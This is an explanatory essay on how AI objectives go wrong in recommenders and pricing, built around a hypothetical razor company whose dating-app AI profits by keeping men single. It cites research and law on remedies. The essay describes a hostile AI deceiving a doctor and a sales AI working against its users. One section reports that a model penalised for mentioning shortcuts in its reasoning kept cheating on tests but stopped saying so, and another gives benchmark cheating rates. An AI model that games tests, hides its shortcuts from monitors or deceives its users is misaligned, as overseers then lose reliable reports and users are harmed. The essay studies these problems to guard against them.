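The company can partly escape this conflict by giving the AI a short-term objective and having people review the long-run results. If the reviewers kept whichever version had sold the most razors by December, they would bring back the one-year horizon. It is much safer for them to discard only the versions that left customers worse off.

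### What to tell an AI that may be hostile

A company can also limit what an AI knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a doctor who is unsure whether her AI is trying to help or harm her patients. She knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient scores 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and not treating scores 0. With no other information, she treats nobody.

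Now she lets the AI see an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Suppose the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. A helpful AI tells her so, and she averages 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that it works for two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie matches the overall success rate, which is the only figure she can check. She treats everyone in the larger group and averages −0.6.

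A hostile AI can do less harm when the attribute is rarer. Suppose the treatment works for 25% of patients, and the attribute separates 1% of them from the other 99%. Even if the AI claims that all the successes are in the larger group, the claimed success rate there is only 25 in 99, so the doctor still won't treat them. The AI can cause her to mistreat at most 1% of her patients. But this protection disappears if the treatment works for 50% of patients, because the same lie raises the larger group's claimed success rate to 50 in 99, just over half, and she treats them all.

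Fudenberg and Liang conclude that a designer who wants some of the benefit of revealing attributes at limited risk should reveal only those that identify small groups with a high need, and treat everyone else as one group. The razor company could tell its AI which men have just bought a new handle, because they will soon need blades, and tell it nothing about the other men.

The model is deliberately pessimistic because its hostile AI has the true information and pursues the worst outcome, whereas the razor AI only pursues sales. But it is optimistic in assuming that the AI learns nothing beyond what the designer reveals. That assumption can fail, which is why deleting the marital status field achieves so little. In the earlier example, a model that guessed who was single from other records kept half of the extra revenue from favouring single men.

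Deleting the field also makes the bias harder to detect, because the company can no longer count how many of its offers went to single men. The company would do better to hide the field from the AI and keep it for an auditor.

### Correcting the objective later

A good objective can become a bad one as a system optimises it further, but, as in the ten-unit example, the rising figure doesn't show when to stop. Facebook took about three years to cut the weight of angry reactions to zero.

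A comparison group, or *holdout*, can provide the missing signal. The company leaves some users on the old system for months and compares them with users on the new one. But the effects may be too small for a small company to detect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that broad measures such as well-being have typically moved by less than 0.05 standard deviations in ranking experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual significance level, a company needs about 6,300 people in each group, far more than the razor company's 1,000 customers.

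Narrower questions are easier to answer. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but could hardly change general well-being. If 20% of the men in the dating app's comparison group found a partner within a year, compared with 17% of the other men, about 2,600 men in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

### Can users steer the algorithm themselves?

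Users might correct an algorithm by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how hard this is. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a thoughtful self decides whether to start on an item and an impulsive self decides how long to continue. Suppose a listener who is trying to work would gain more from calm music, but it holds her for only 10 minutes, while a singer's hits hold her for 20. If she always accepts the hits, an algorithm that maximises listening time will keep playing them. She has to refuse them more than half the time before calm music produces more listening time.

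With each refusal, she gives up something now to get better recommendations later. Suppose, to simplify, that a hit is worth 1 to her and a calm song 1.5, and that she must refuse four hits before the algorithm changes course. She loses 4 and then gains an extra 0.5 per calm song, so she needs eight calm songs to make up the loss. A listener who thinks only five songs ahead will accept the hits. Shirali defines the *burden of alignment* as the shortest planning horizon at which steering the algorithm benefits the user, and proves that users with shorter horizons end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own.

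A signal that takes the user a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for them, can shorten this horizon considerably. If our listener lost 0.5 by making one such click, and it changed the recommendations at once, a single song would make up the loss. This result is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves.

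Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Their feedback can still be useful. When Facebook used clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Organised groups can abuse the same controls to bury posts they oppose, so some platforms limit the weight they give this feedback.

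Steering would backfire for users of the razor company's dating app. Shirali's listener has some power over the algorithm because it loses listening time when she refuses a song. A man who refuses a poor match stays single and buys more razors, which helps the dating app's algorithm meet its sales target.

### When a penalty becomes a proxy

If the company can't find a good measure to reward, it might penalise bad behaviour instead, but it would also need a way to measure that behaviour.

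Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes mentions a shortcut, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

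Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 openly and 11 silently. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, about 80 openly and 46 silently. Open shortcuts would then have fallen by only a tenth, so the 61% mostly reflects a change in wording. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, but a developer who watched only the wording would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

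The razor company would make the same mistake if it penalised its AI for writing "keep him single" in its planning notes. It would learn more by reading the notes without penalising what they contain. It could instead penalise the AI when fewer men find partners than in the comparison group. That measure is harder to fake, but an AI that introduced men to women who left them after a month would still score well.

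Developers have evidently found ways to reduce cheating, at least in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other companies exceeded 10%. Gray Swan warns that even low rates add up. An agent with 100 independent chances to cheat in a day has a 55% chance of cheating at least once if its rate is 0.8%, and a 98% chance if its rate is 4.1%. The scores also may not apply to teams of agents, given how readily Vaid's agents copied one another.

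### What the law requires

Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required very large platforms to offer users at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling them. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users on the non-profiled feed once they had chosen it, because its apps kept returning them to the profiled one.

An option that people must find for themselves probably changes little. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that 1% to 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. This supports the European Commission's suggestion that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, though hiding likes is a much smaller change.

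American rules on feeds mainly protect children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing under-18s a feed ranked using their personal data unless a parent consents. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finishes the rules. California passed a similar law the same year, and the industry group NetChoice challenged it in court. Both laws push platforms towards chronological feeds for children, although such feeds showed adults more posts from untrustworthy sources in the 2020 election experiment.

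Most of the rules on individual prices require disclosure. Since May 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025. The razor company would have to attach one to its bachelor discount there, but would not have to disclose that the discount depends on a man's love life. The FTC's proposed policy would also rely on disclosure, and Maryland's prohibitions are still an exception.

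There seems to be little published evidence of how any of these laws has affected feeds or prices. The best measurement of a legal remedy is still the audit of Meta's housing adverts, which found more balanced audiences at a higher cost.

The razor company's dating app would probably be too small for the EU's rules on very large platforms, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation might still stop it. Under that regulation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse them for an incompatible purpose without consent. A man who tells the app what he wants in a partner has not agreed to let the company use his answers to sell him blades.
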